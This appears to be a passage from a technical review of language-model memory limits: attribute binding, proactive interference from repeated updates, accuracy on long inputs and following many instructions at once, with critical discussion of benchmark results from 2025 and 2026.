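Larger models seem to use much the same methods as smaller ones, but more reliably. Feng and Steinhardt could exchange labels more effectively in larger models, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a stronger positional signal in the larger Qwen2.5 models. The best evidence of a new ability comes from *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026), which used sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The word "food" belongs to two statements, and both people come before it, so one vector probably has to hold two pairings.

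Qwen3-32B did barely better than guessing, and even much larger open models often failed. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Models did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where each pairing can have its own token. The difficulty therefore comes from putting two pairings in one place rather than from the number of facts. The study did not establish how the two strongest models overcome it.

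### Failure to store and failure to retrieve

A falling accuracy curve cannot reveal whether a model failed to store a pair or failed to retrieve it. Ravulapalli and Chadha demonstrate this with a formula. Suppose a model stores the right value with probability *s*, retrieves a stored value with probability *a*, and otherwise guesses correctly with probability *b*. Its accuracy is

*p* = *b* + (1 − *b*)*sa*

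A model that stores everything and retrieves half of it has the same accuracy as one that stores half and retrieves all of that.

The 256 tokens of unrelated text may have made every pair harder to recall without reducing the number that a model could keep apart. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that capacity roughly halved when they judged it by each model's accuracy without the text. But the text also reduced accuracy with a single pair, by a median of 14 percentage points, and when they allowed for this, median capacity hardly changed.

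Swapping vectors can provide more direct evidence. Bogdan and Lindsey gave Qwen3-32B lists of characters, such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." Probes could read Alice's trait from the vectors at both her description and Bob's. Swapping the vectors at Bob's description did not change the model's answer about who was tall, but swapping those at Alice's description did. The model used the copy at Bob's description for other questions, such as who came after Alice. A model can therefore contain a fact in a form that it does not use for the question at hand.

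The blurred positions in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments are mainly a retrieval problem, since the word "jam" is still in the input and the model can find it using other signals. But the blurring starts when the model reads the list and gives neighbouring groups similar labels, so better retrieval could not fully correct it.

### From templates to ordinary text

In most of these experiments, each name and attribute occurs once, and the pairs appear in a clear order. In ordinary text, a person may have many attributes, some of which change, and "she" may refer to someone named three sentences earlier, so it is unclear which pair would count as "the second pair".

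Gur-Arieh and colleagues got the same results when they chose each clause's wording at random from twelve options. They also inserted filler sentences, such as "this is a known fact", between the groups. The pattern held when the text was ten times as long, but with more filler the associated word had less influence and positional information became less precise. At 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

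In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied passages with several facts about each person, such as where they were born and where they live now. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, the labels formed a grid, with one direction for the person and another for the kind of fact. Disturbing the vectors along these directions lowered accuracy, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect. The grid remained when the researchers left out or reordered some facts about the later people.

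These passages were still synthetic, although a language model had paraphrased them to make them more natural. In a collection of real documents, Dai and colleagues could identify the signal when a passage resembled their training examples. Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which LLaMA linked the attribute directly to the name instead of using binding IDs. There is good evidence that models can use such labels, but it is unknown how often they do so in ordinary text, or how many people and facts they could keep apart there.

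## Remembering the latest of many updates

Unlike the attributes in the previous section, values in a medical record or a long conversation change, and often only the latest one matters. The earlier values remain in a transformer's input and can interfere with recall of the latest. Psychologists use the term proactive interference for older memories disrupting a newer one that shares their cue, as when someone changes a password but types the old one.

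In *Unable to Forget*, Chupei Wang and Jiaqiu Vince Sun (2025) measured this interference with streams of updates. A short stream with three keys might read:

> visual art: Braque; tools: plunger; visual art: Pollock; landform: plain; tools: ruler; landform: valley; visual art: seascape; landform: dune; tools: hammer

The right answers are "seascape" for visual art, "hammer" for tools and "dune" for landform. The full test had 46 keys with 3 to 400 values each, mixed in random order, and the model had to give the last value of every key.

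### The decline in accuracy

Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates per key, so doubling from 10 to 20 lowered accuracy by about as many percentage points as doubling from 100 to 200. Small models declined fastest. Medium-sized models started with perfect scores, but all except one had fallen to zero by 400 updates, while the largest still did fairly well.

Most wrong answers were overwritten values of the right key. With few updates, these wrong values usually came from just before the last update. With more updates, the errors spread to much earlier values, and under the heaviest loads the models also invented values or left keys out.

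Wang and Sun summarise each model's results in an Interference Endurance Score, the area under its accuracy curve with the number of updates on a logarithmic scale. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, repeated the test on 39 models with up to 300 updates, and their version of the score has a maximum of about 188. A model whose accuracy fell in a straight line from 100% to zero on that scale would score 94. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170, GPT-5 scored 99 and the smallest Llama model scored 1. Average accuracy fell from 94% with three updates to 3% with 300. The models gave no value in 43% of their errors. About 97% of the wrong values they did give were overwritten ones, and almost none were invented.

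*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows how attention dilution could produce such a decline if the model picks each value with a probability equal to its share of the attention. When the current value's attention score is 4 higher than each old value's, the probability of picking it is 96% with 2 old values, 85% with 10, 52% with 50 and 15% with 300. With the number of old values on a logarithmic scale, the curve is S-shaped with a nearly straight middle.

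### Input length, number of keys and model size

More updates also make the input longer, which alone might lower accuracy. To test this, Wang and Sun fixed the number of updates at either 125 or 350 for each of the 46 keys and varied only how many keys the model had to report. Accuracy again fell with the logarithm of that number. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, was right nearly 100% of the time when it had to report two keys and less than 5% when it had to report all 46.

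Input length cannot explain this decline, and neither can the number of old values, because each key had at least 124 of them whether the model reported two keys or 46. The experiment shows that reporting more keys at once is harder, but it does not show that more updates per key make the task harder at a fixed length.

Guo and colleagues found that a variable's old values interfere with recalling its latest one, even when the model has to report only one key. They updated one variable repeatedly and used unrelated lines to keep the length constant. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the variable had only one value, and became less accurate as old values accumulated. In 331 of its 333 errors, it gave an old value. GPT-4o made seven errors in texts of 320 lines with 64 old values, but none in texts of the same length without them.

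Larger models resisted interference better in Wang and Sun's tests, but the length of the context window made no difference. Together, size and window length explained 26% of the variation between 30 models. Chattaraj and Raj found no significant effect of size, which explained only 6% of the variation. They suggest this is because their sample had more mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. They also had to estimate the sizes of commercial models, so the effect of size remains uncertain.

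### Gradual decline and sudden collapse

Accuracy declined gradually when Wang and Sun gave the updates in random order. When they gave them in strict sequence, it stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of updates, which differed between models, then dropped abruptly to nearly zero. They do not explain the sudden drop.

Each model may have a sharp limit in both cases, with random order moving it from one stream to the next. Averaging over many streams would then turn sudden collapses into a gradual decline. Streams in strict order all have the same layout, so they would collapse at about the same number of updates.

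Chattaraj and Raj's results fit this explanation. With 200 or more updates in random order, accuracy across keys alternated between above 85% and below 5% from run to run, a split that the smooth average hides. Nobody has yet tested whether the layout of a stream determines whether a run scores high or low.

### One limit or a difficulty with order

Wang and Sun argue that all these declines reflect a single limited capacity to resist interference, similar to human working memory. Their main evidence is that accuracy fell in much the same way with more updates, more keys and longer values. They lengthened the values by joining several words, as in "AppleOrangeBanana". With 20 updates per key, accuracy fell below 40% for every model when values were ten words long, and below 5% for nearly all of them when values were forty words long.

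Accuracy may fall with longer values because the model has to reproduce the whole string exactly, so errors accumulate. A model that gets each word right 91% of the time will get a ten-word value right 39% of the time and a forty-word value right 2% of the time. A decline like the one from repeated updates therefore does not show that longer values use up the same capacity.

Chattaraj and Raj tested the claim more directly by also asking for the first value of each key. The streams were identical, so the models faced the same number of competing values in both tasks. All 39 models did better on first values, with an average accuracy of 96% at 50 updates and 25% at 300. If both tasks depended on one capacity, models that were good at one should also have been good at the other. The correlation between scores on the two tasks was only 0.21, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

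A key's first value may be easier to identify than its last because tokens attend only to earlier ones. When the model processes the first value, it can already mark it as the first. Another update could follow any value, so the model can identify the last one only later, by comparing the positions of all the key's values.

Guo and colleagues prove that without information about order, a model choosing among *m* values of a key would pick the latest with probability only 1/*m*. Models do have this information, but its usual form does not guarantee that newer values score higher. Many transformers rotate attention queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions, so the match between them rises and falls with distance. In a simple case where the rotation repeats every ten tokens, the odds are about six to one in favour of a current value one token back over an old one five tokens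 back. If both are five tokens farther away, the same odds favour the old value. Real models combine many rotations and can learn to favour recent values.

Other tests also suggest that retrieval and keeping track of changes are separate abilities. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that makes each decision in a single pass. Jev found individual entries without error in logs of up to 20,000 tokens. When a question depended on all of a user's updates, Jev made mistakes with as few as two updates, and with 16 it was right between 53% and 80% of the time. Of its 145 wrong answers, 134 gave an earlier state of the same user. According to research cited in *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026), language models combine the relevant facts when they reach the question instead of updating a record as they read.

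The evidence therefore favours the explanation that models have trouble telling the order of updates over the explanation that a single capacity fills up. A common cause is still possible, because recalling first and last values could depend on different stages of one process, as Chattaraj and Raj acknowledge. The two explanations are also partly compatible, because more old values give the model more candidates whose order it has to compare.

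### How far the comparison with people holds

Wang and Sun contrast the models' continuing decline with human memory, citing work by Oberauer and Vockenberg (2009) in which people's recall levelled off as interference increased. The usual explanation is that people detach an old value from its cue when they learn a new one.

But Wang and Sun did not test people on their streams, and a person listening to one would face a different task from the model's. With 46 keys, the listener would have to remember 46 current values, more than ten times Cowan's estimate of about four units, and would probably fail even with three updates per key. A model has the whole stream in its input, so its task is closer to that of a person reading the stream on paper. The reader could search backwards from the end for each key, and the number of old values would hardly matter.

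In comparable experiments, learning new material usually harms people's memory of old material more than old material harms their memory of new material, although this depends on the procedure. All the models in Chattaraj and Raj's study showed the opposite pattern. The human results are useful for forming hypotheses about models, but they do not show that models have the same kind of limit.

### Storage and selection

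Guo and colleagues used probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to find out whether models fail to store the new value or fail to select it. When the models answered with an old value, the probes gave the current one an average probability of 85% in Qwen and 82% in Llama. Probes trained on shuffled labels gave it 3% to 6%. The current value was therefore usually still present in the models' vectors.

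This may not hold for every model. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested Pythia-1.4B, an older and smaller model, on pairs that a later instruction had overwritten. When the model failed, probes did little better than their baseline.

Further experiments suggest that Qwen's attention contributes to its errors. When Qwen answered wrongly, the share of its attention on old values was 19 percentage points higher than when it answered correctly. Guo and colleagues then replaced parts of failed runs with the corresponding parts of successful ones. Replacing the keys of the old values closed 49% of the gap between failure and success, while replacing the key of the current value made the error worse. In Llama, the difference in attention was only about one percentage point and could be due to chance.

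### Instructions, resets and shifted attention

Wang and Sun inserted instructions into the stream, such as telling the model to forget all previous updates to a key or to pay close attention to the ones that followed. The instruction to forget improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and it made GPT-4.1 mini worse. Many wrong answers were now values from just before the instruction, as though it had drawn attention to what it was meant to remove. Asking the models which part of the stream mattered did not help either, though they correctly answered that it was the end.

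Guo and colleagues found a similar effect in conversations about preferences. They told Qwen2.5-7B that an old preference was no longer current, either long before the question or just before it. The model answered with an old preference 15% of the time when told early and 37% of the time when told late. GPT-4o never answered with an old preference.

A fake conversation worked better. Wang and Sun interrupted the stream 120 updates before the end with a question about the current values and an invented answer from the assistant. They then presented the remaining updates as a new task. With this reset, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates per key as it normally did at 30 to 45. The reset removed only part of the interference, since the 120 updates after it amounted to just two or three per key, far fewer than 30 to 45. It also discourages a model from using earlier information, which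 would be harmful if some of that information still mattered.

Researchers can also change a model's attention directly. Guo and colleagues used a simple program to find the current and old values in each conversation, then raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones. For comparison, they left attention unchanged and stated the current value just before the question.

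| Model | No help | Current value stated | Attention shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16% | 99% | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28% | 69% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 65% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 98% | 81% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47% | 83% | 92% |

The Llama models often gave an old value, or some other wrong answer, even when the right one came right before the question. Shifting attention helped them more, which is good evidence that selection was a large part of their problem. But both methods depend on a program that already has the answer.

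### Removing outdated values

Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, proposes a method called SleepGate, which a model learns during training. The name comes from the idea that sleep helps the brain discard outdated memories. The method works in three steps:

1. It compares the stored entries and marks one as outdated if a later entry seems to concern the same thing.
2. A small network gives each entry a retention score *r* between 0 and 1.
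3. The model adds 5 log *r* to the entry's attention score. At *r* = 0.01, this is about −23, which reduces the entry's weight by a factor of about ten billion.

Xie tested SleepGate on a transformer with only 793,000 parameters, using streams about a single key.

| Updates | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleepGate | 82.5% | 99.5% | 97% | 73.5% | 30.5% | 16.5% |
| Ordinary attention | 8% | 3.5% | 2% | 3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |

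The comparison is weak evidence about interference, because the ordinary transformer was right only 8% of the time after a single update, when there was no old value to interfere. The transformer had evidently not learned the basic task. SleepGate may have helped mainly by making the task easier to learn.

At 30 updates, the model gave an outdated value 62% of the time. The more plausible of two explanations is that the method can no longer tell so many similar entries apart. Xie also partly attributes the failure to small amounts of attention that remain on the 29 old values, but at a retention score of 0.01 these would have almost no weight even in total.

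Xie also explains the decline in large models by assuming that they spread attention evenly over all *n* updates, so accuracy is 1/*n*. This would give 33% at three updates, but Chattaraj and Raj measured an average of 94%. So large models have some ability to favour the latest value, and a remedy would have to improve on that ability.

### Reasoning models and newer systems

Written reasoning did little to help models from early 2025. Wang and Sun compared four models with versions that reasoned before answering, and only one of the reasoning versions did better. They could test the reasoning versions only up to about 100 updates because the reasoning became too long.

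Chattaraj and Raj found an even larger contrast. OpenAI's o1 recalled first values perfectly at 300 updates but came 35th of 39 on last values, with a score of 22. A model would get exactly this score if it were always right at three updates and never right from ten onwards. Such a sudden drop may mean that o1 failed to produce a usable answer, so the result is weak evidence about interference. Some of the study's figures also conflict. GPT-5's overall score for first values implies nearly perfect accuracy throughout, but its listed accuracy at 300 updates is 38%.

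Newer reasoning models do much better when they have to report only one value. Guo and colleagues gave several models 36 conversations in which an item had 256 old values.

| Model | Current value | Old value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 3 | 31 |
| GPT-4o, brief reasoning | 4 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 0 |

The newer models also coped with updates to several requirements. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each had to make bookings or schedules after users changed their requirements many times. Depending on the model, they chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. In the remaining cases they gave no usable answer, rather than one based on outdated requirements.

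Even the stronger models of 2026 often failed when each update depended on the ones before it. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels among 16 slots, and asked which parcel was in a given slot at the end. The model had to ignore some of the operations. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. In nine other cases, Opus reached its limit of 128,000 output tokens without answering. Both models were right every time when the prompt listed the final contents of the slots.

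All 13 of Opus's wrong answers named a parcel that had been in the slot earlier. This is weak evidence of proactive interference, since there were only 16 parcels and most or all had probably been in the slot at some point. Accumulated errors are a simpler explanation. Opus usually started at the end of the log and traced the parcel backwards. In one failed case, it followed 210 moves correctly before making a mistake about three quarters of the way back, so a full trace would have taken about 280 moves. Even with 99.8% accuracy on each move, Opus would complete a trace of that length without error only 57% of the time, close to its 58% accuracy on the cases it finished.

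### Keeping a running record

If a model has trouble working out the current state from a long history, stating that state regularly should help. GPT-5.6 Sol got every answer wrong in four of Guo and colleagues' trial logs, but got all four right when they inserted an accurate list of the slots' contents before the last 512 operations. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) also reports a large improvement when researchers restated the values every 128 tokens.

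*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested this on a long, easy task in which a model had to keep a count. If a wrong number entered the model's own record, the model kept counting from it. When the exact count appeared before every message, the model made no counting errors, even with material in the prompt that otherwise disrupted its counting. Stating the count only once did not reliably prevent errors.

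The researchers supplied the correct state in all of these experiments. A model that keeps its own table has to update it correctly each time, and any mistake carries over into later entries. It also needs enough room to write. In six of its nine unfinished answers, Opus began by tracking all 16 slots from the start of the log, and Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of space in this way on all four of its logs.

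A record that the model keeps for itself may still be useful in ordinary work, where changes are fewer. *DSV-Mem* (2026), a test of AI agents in professional tasks, found that accuracy depended more on the number of relevant updates than on the amount of irrelevant text. Lost or merged updates accounted for 30% of errors, and outdated values for 27%. The paper proposes that agents keep a simple ledger of changes.

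A short program would eliminate the problem for streams like those of Wang and Sun by replacing a key's value whenever a new one arrives, no matter how many values came before. Guo and colleagues did not let the models run code on their logs, so their results do not show how reliably a model would write such a program. In ordinary conversation, the model would also have to recognise what counts as an update before a program could record it.

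## Using facts in long documents

A model can lose accuracy on a long input even when only one fact in it matters and no later text replaces that fact. The cause is hard to identify because longer documents usually differ from shorter ones in several ways at once. They have more tokens, the relevant fact may be farther from the question, and more passages may resemble that fact. Questions about long documents also tend to require more facts.

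### Hidden sentences

In the simplest test, needle in a haystack, a model must answer a question about a sentence (the "needle") inserted into a long text. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) argues that the needle is easier to find because it has nothing to do with the text around it. RULER, a 2024 benchmark, added other kinds of needles and further artificial tasks, such as tracing a value through several variables or answering a question from a set of documents.

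Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that models have more trouble with facts in the middle of the input than with those at the beginning or end. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, therefore put the facts at the very beginning when they wanted to make retrieval as easy as possible.

### Facts that share no words with the question

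In most of these tests, the question repeats some of the words in the hidden sentence. NoLiMa, from 2025, removes this clue. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. Kutomanov reports that eleven of thirteen models lost over half of their accuracy on NoLiMa by 32,000 tokens.

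*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) tested two small Alibaba models on NoLiMa and on a RULER task whose questions, unlike NoLiMa's, usually share words with the passage that answers them.

| Model and test | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RULER | 86.4% | 77.0% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 17.2% | 53% |
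| Qwen3-4B, RULER | 85.2% | 75.4% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 4.0% | 87% |

The same increase in length reduced the models' accuracy by about a tenth on RULER and by more than half on NoLiMa. Wording may not account for the whole difference, because NoLiMa also requires general knowledge and uses a different kind of filler text.

Attention dilution would produce this pattern. Under the softmax formula, if a text becomes eight times as long, the right token's score needs to lead the others by only about 2.1 more to keep the same weight. A shared word may already give the token a large enough lead, but the looser association between an opera house and a city may not.

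The same paper proposes a method that adjusts the model's position information based on the question. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa accuracy from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. The gain at 4,000 tokens shows that position matters even in fairly short texts. But accuracy still fell by about half between the two lengths, so the method did little to reduce the decline.

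A model that answers a NoLiMa question wrongly may have failed to find the relevant sentence, or found it but failed to connect it to the question. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends the benchmark to texts of a million characters and requires models to cite the sentence they relied on, which helps to distinguish the two failures. The paper attributes wrong answers mainly to failure to find the sentence.

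### Length without distraction

Du and colleagues looked for cases in which a model has the facts but still gets the answer wrong. In one example, the prompt stated that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 + 46. The model correctly answered 146. When the researchers put 25,000 spaces between the problem and the question, the model wrote that x2 equals 100, but three steps later it wrote that it could not work out x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

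Their main experiment had four tasks: adding three numbers from a list of 50 named variables, school mathematics, multiple-choice questions and programming. The facts came first, then filler, then the question. In a separate run, the researchers asked the models to recite the facts and the question exactly. When essays were used as filler to bring the total to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without error, about as many as in short prompts, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24 percentage points.

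Perfect recitation does not quite prove perfect retrieval, though. To recite a list, a model only has to copy one token after another, but to add three of the 50 numbers, it has to find each one by name. With about 7,000 tokens of essays in the prompt, Llama's accuracy on the addition task fell by 59 points, while its recitation score fell by only 8. Part of the loss in accuracy may come from picking the wrong variables. Recitation is better evidence of retrieval for the multiple-choice questions, because the model needs the whole problem rather than a few entries from it.

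The researchers then made the filler less distracting. In one version, they used only blanks. In another, they blocked the model from attending to the filler, leaving only the facts and the question, separated by a gap. The table shows how many percentage points the models lost with 30,000 tokens of each type of filler.

| Model and task | Blanks | Blocked filler |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, adding variables | 48 | 50 |
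| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 7 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 19 | 50 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 30 | 15 |

Blocked filler gets no attention weight, so it can't dilute attention or interfere with the facts. The only remaining difference from the short prompt is distance. Both models rotate their queries and keys by angles that depend on position. Du and colleagues connect the drop in performance to earlier findings that training includes too few examples of some distances.

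However, ordinary text never contains a gap of 30,000 positions with nothing in it. On mathematics and programming, Llama did much worse with blocked filler than with blanks, although blocking should have made the task easier. The unnatural gap probably caused some of the drop in performance, so these figures may overstate the effect of distance in ordinary text.

In a further control, the researchers put the blanks before the facts, so the facts stayed right next to the question. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. The blanks could have caused this loss, since the model could again attend to them, but distance between the facts and the question could not. Another possible cause is that a prompt starting with 30,000 spaces is unlike nearly everything in a model's training data.

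The title's claim that length alone hurts therefore combines two effects, one from distance and one from the extra tokens. To show a further effect of length, the researchers would have had to put blocked filler before the facts. That should make almost no difference in Llama and Mistral, because their attention depends on the distance between tokens, not on their distance from the start.

The blanks lowered larger models' scores much less. GPT-4o added the variables perfectly at every length but lost 7 points on mathematics, 3 on programming and 1 on the multiple-choice questions. Gemini 2.0 lost at most 4 points on any task at 30,000 blanks, and gained 6 on mathematics.

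The figures for Claude are less reliable. The paper calls the model Claude 3.5 in one place and Claude 3.7 in another, and it lists identical results for two unrelated tasks. Claude's accuracy on multiple-choice questions reportedly fell from 82% to 15%. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so Claude may have refused to answer or answered in an unusable form.

### Shortening the input

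If distance and extra tokens cause the loss, a model should recover when it gets the same facts in a short prompt. Du and colleagues asked Mistral to write out the relevant facts from the long input, then gave it only those facts and the question. When the input included about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised its accuracy on mathematics from 36% to 67%. Accuracy also rose from 71% to 76% without filler, so a small part of the 31-point gain had nothing to do with length.

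GPT-4o gained at most 4 points from the same method on two RULER tasks. It had less to gain, and some of its improvement again came at the shortest length.

The method works only if the model selects the right facts. The program LLMLingua-2 also shortens inputs, by deleting words that seem to carry little information. In the tests of the two Alibaba models, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on RULER at 32,000 tokens from 77% to 49%.

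### Passages that resemble the answer

Guo and colleagues varied the number of outdated values in texts of constant length. MRCR, a benchmark from OpenAI, instead keeps the number of competing passages constant while the text gets longer. The input is a long conversation in which the user has asked for the same kind of text several times. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* gives the example of asking for the second poem about tapirs. The poems share a topic, so the model has to know their order to return the right one. Order was also the main difficulty with repeated updates.

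The current version usually has eight such texts. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship model, reports that Astra scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of 512,000 to a million. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. Longer conversations also contain more writing that a model could confuse with the right text, so the decline is not purely an effect of length.

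The developer reported these scores itself. R&D World cautions that Anthropic also reported its own earlier result, and that the change to eight texts makes older scores hard to compare. The article says Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored only 26.3% in November 2025.

Newer models do not always do better. The technology site allthings.how lists scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor, Opus 4.7, taken from the system card, the document released with Opus 4.7. The score with eight texts fell from 91.9% to 59.2% at 256,000 tokens and from 78.3% to 32.2% at a million, although Opus 4.7 was better at programming and accepted inputs just as long. General ability and context window size therefore do not determine how well a model tells similar passages apart.

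Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) reports more broadly that the 18 models it tested become less reliable as the input grows, even on simple tasks. According to ZenML's summary, accuracy was also affected by the similarity between question and answer, the presence of distractors and the structure of the surrounding text. Chroma benefits from the finding about long inputs because it sells retrieval software, which picks out a few relevant passages so that a model need not read everything. The tests date from July 2025, and the models included GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, which are now several generations old.

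### Combining facts from different places

In one RULER task, the answer is in a single document, while another task usually requires combining facts from two. When Du and colleagues increased the input from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90% to 88% on the first task and from 71% to 63% on the second.

GraphWalks, another benchmark from OpenAI, requires the model to use many more facts. It fills the input with a network of links between nodes whose names are random strings. In the parents task, the model must name every node that links to a given one. In the search task, it must name all the nodes a certain number of links away from a starting node. The parents task is a set of separate lookups of the same name, whereas each step of the search depends on the one before.

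Anthropic reported the following scores in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. Each score combines the share of correct nodes a model found with the share of its answers that were correct.

| Task and model | 256,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Parents, Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96% | 97.5% |
| Parents, Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3% | 83.3% |
| Parents, GPT-5.5 | 90.1% | 58.5% |
| Search, Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1% | 79.4% |
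| Search, Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9% | 68.1% |
| Search, GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 45.4% |

Scores from the two companies are only roughly comparable. OpenAI reported GPT-5.5's scores, while Anthropic corrected the scoring for its own models and reworded the search question to make it clearer.

Longer inputs here also contain larger networks, with more links to search, so the decline from left to right has more than one cause. Comparing the two tasks at the same length is more informative. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5% on the separate lookups and 79.4% on the search. Accumulated errors could explain much of this gap, because a model that misses one node early in the search also misses the nodes it can reach only through that one.

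One month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 measured performance on long inputs with ProgramBench rather than MRCR or GraphWalks. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form and its documentation. Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden tests after one session of up to a million tokens and 93% after five. This task is closer to real work, but a failed test could come from a programming mistake as easily as from a forgotten fact.

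### How much each cause contributes

These experiments used different tasks and models, so we can't combine their results to work out how much of a performance loss comes from length, position, similarity or the number of facts. They do allow rough estimates.

The best evidence on the effect of position comes from comparing blanks before the facts with blanks after them. Llama lost 48 points on the addition task when the blanks separated the facts from the question, but at most 20 when they came before the facts. At least 28 of the 48 points therefore depended on where the facts were. For Mistral on mathematics, at least 13 of the 30 points lost depended on position. Length itself can explain at most the remaining losses, and even these may partly reflect how strange the prompts were. GPT-4o lost between 0 and 7 points, so length and distance together had little effect on it at 30,000 tokens.

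Similar passages and the need to combine facts seem to matter more in strong models. GPT-4o lost four times as many points on the RULER task that requires two documents as on the task that requires one. Between 256,000 and a million tokens, Mythos 5 lost 2.5 points on the parents task but almost 12 on the search. Both comparisons also involve more material to search, so they show that combining facts makes long inputs harder, but not that length alone does.

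The strongest models of 2026 have largely overcome some of the older failures. They can look up scattered facts by an exact name in 256,000 tokens, and Astra can tell eight similar texts apart in twice that length. Searches in which each step depends on the last remain difficult at a million tokens. It is less clear how well these models find a fact that shares no words with the question, because neither OpenAI's results for Astra nor Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 include NoLiMa among their tests of long inputs. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) have since presented newer models, which may do better.

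## Following many instructions in one answer

A model that has found every instruction in a prompt still has to satisfy all of them in one piece of text. This gets harder as instructions are added, partly because each one is another chance to fail. If a model follows each instruction 95% of the time and the failures are independent, it follows all of them in a ten-instruction prompt about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

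| Success on each instruction | All of 5 | All of 10 | All of 20 | All of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 45% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 2% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.02% |

A falling joint score is therefore not evidence that instructions interfere with each other. Kutomanov describes a 2026 study by Eliav in which five models received between 10 and 160 rules. By 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one. As the table shows, a model could score that badly while following 95% of the rules.

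A falling success rate per instruction, such as GPT-4o's in the tests by Harada and colleagues, is better evidence that instructions affect each other. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model remembers the rules less well, because adding rules also makes the task harder. All the rules apply to the same text, and Kutomanov points out that each one narrows the range of answers that can satisfy the others.

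In an extreme case from the coding half of the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro kept every line of code within 79 characters 97% and 99% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% and 20% of the time when there were five other rules. One of those rules required a copy of the MIT licence, which exceeds the limit if a model writes its paragraphs without line breaks. If that caused the drop, the licence rule interfered with the line limit even though a programmer could easily satisfy both, and the models may still have remembered the limit.

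Up to ten instructions, the decline is smooth enough to predict from the number of instructions alone. Harada and colleagues fitted a curve to results for one to nine instructions, and its prediction for ten was off by about 3 percentage points on average.

### Hundreds of keywords

Rules about length, format and punctuation differ in difficulty, so a prompt with more of them may also contain harder ones. Jaroslawicz and colleagues avoided much of this problem in IFScale (2025) by using only one kind of instruction. Each model had to write a business report that included every word on a list of 10 to 500. According to Kutomanov, the best of 20 models included 68% of the words when the list had 500.

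The models' performance declined in three ways. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of words, then worsened quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined linearly. GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined exponentially, with the largest losses at the start. At high loads, most errors were omissions.

A model could get a perfect score by printing the list of words, so the researchers repeated a request if the answer was a plain list. They also repeated it if the answer was a refusal or if another model judged it incoherent. The score therefore reflects both how many words a model can keep track of and how well it can fit hundreds of them into a sensible report. Newer models have replaced all of those named here, so 68% is weak evidence of the limit today.

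### Counting rules with word replacements

In Kutomanov's word-replacement test, the model receives rules such as "lake -> stone" and has to copy a whole text with the replacements made. Each rule applies to a different word, and no replacement word occurs in the original text, so following one rule never changes what another requires. A program can determine the correct word at every position.

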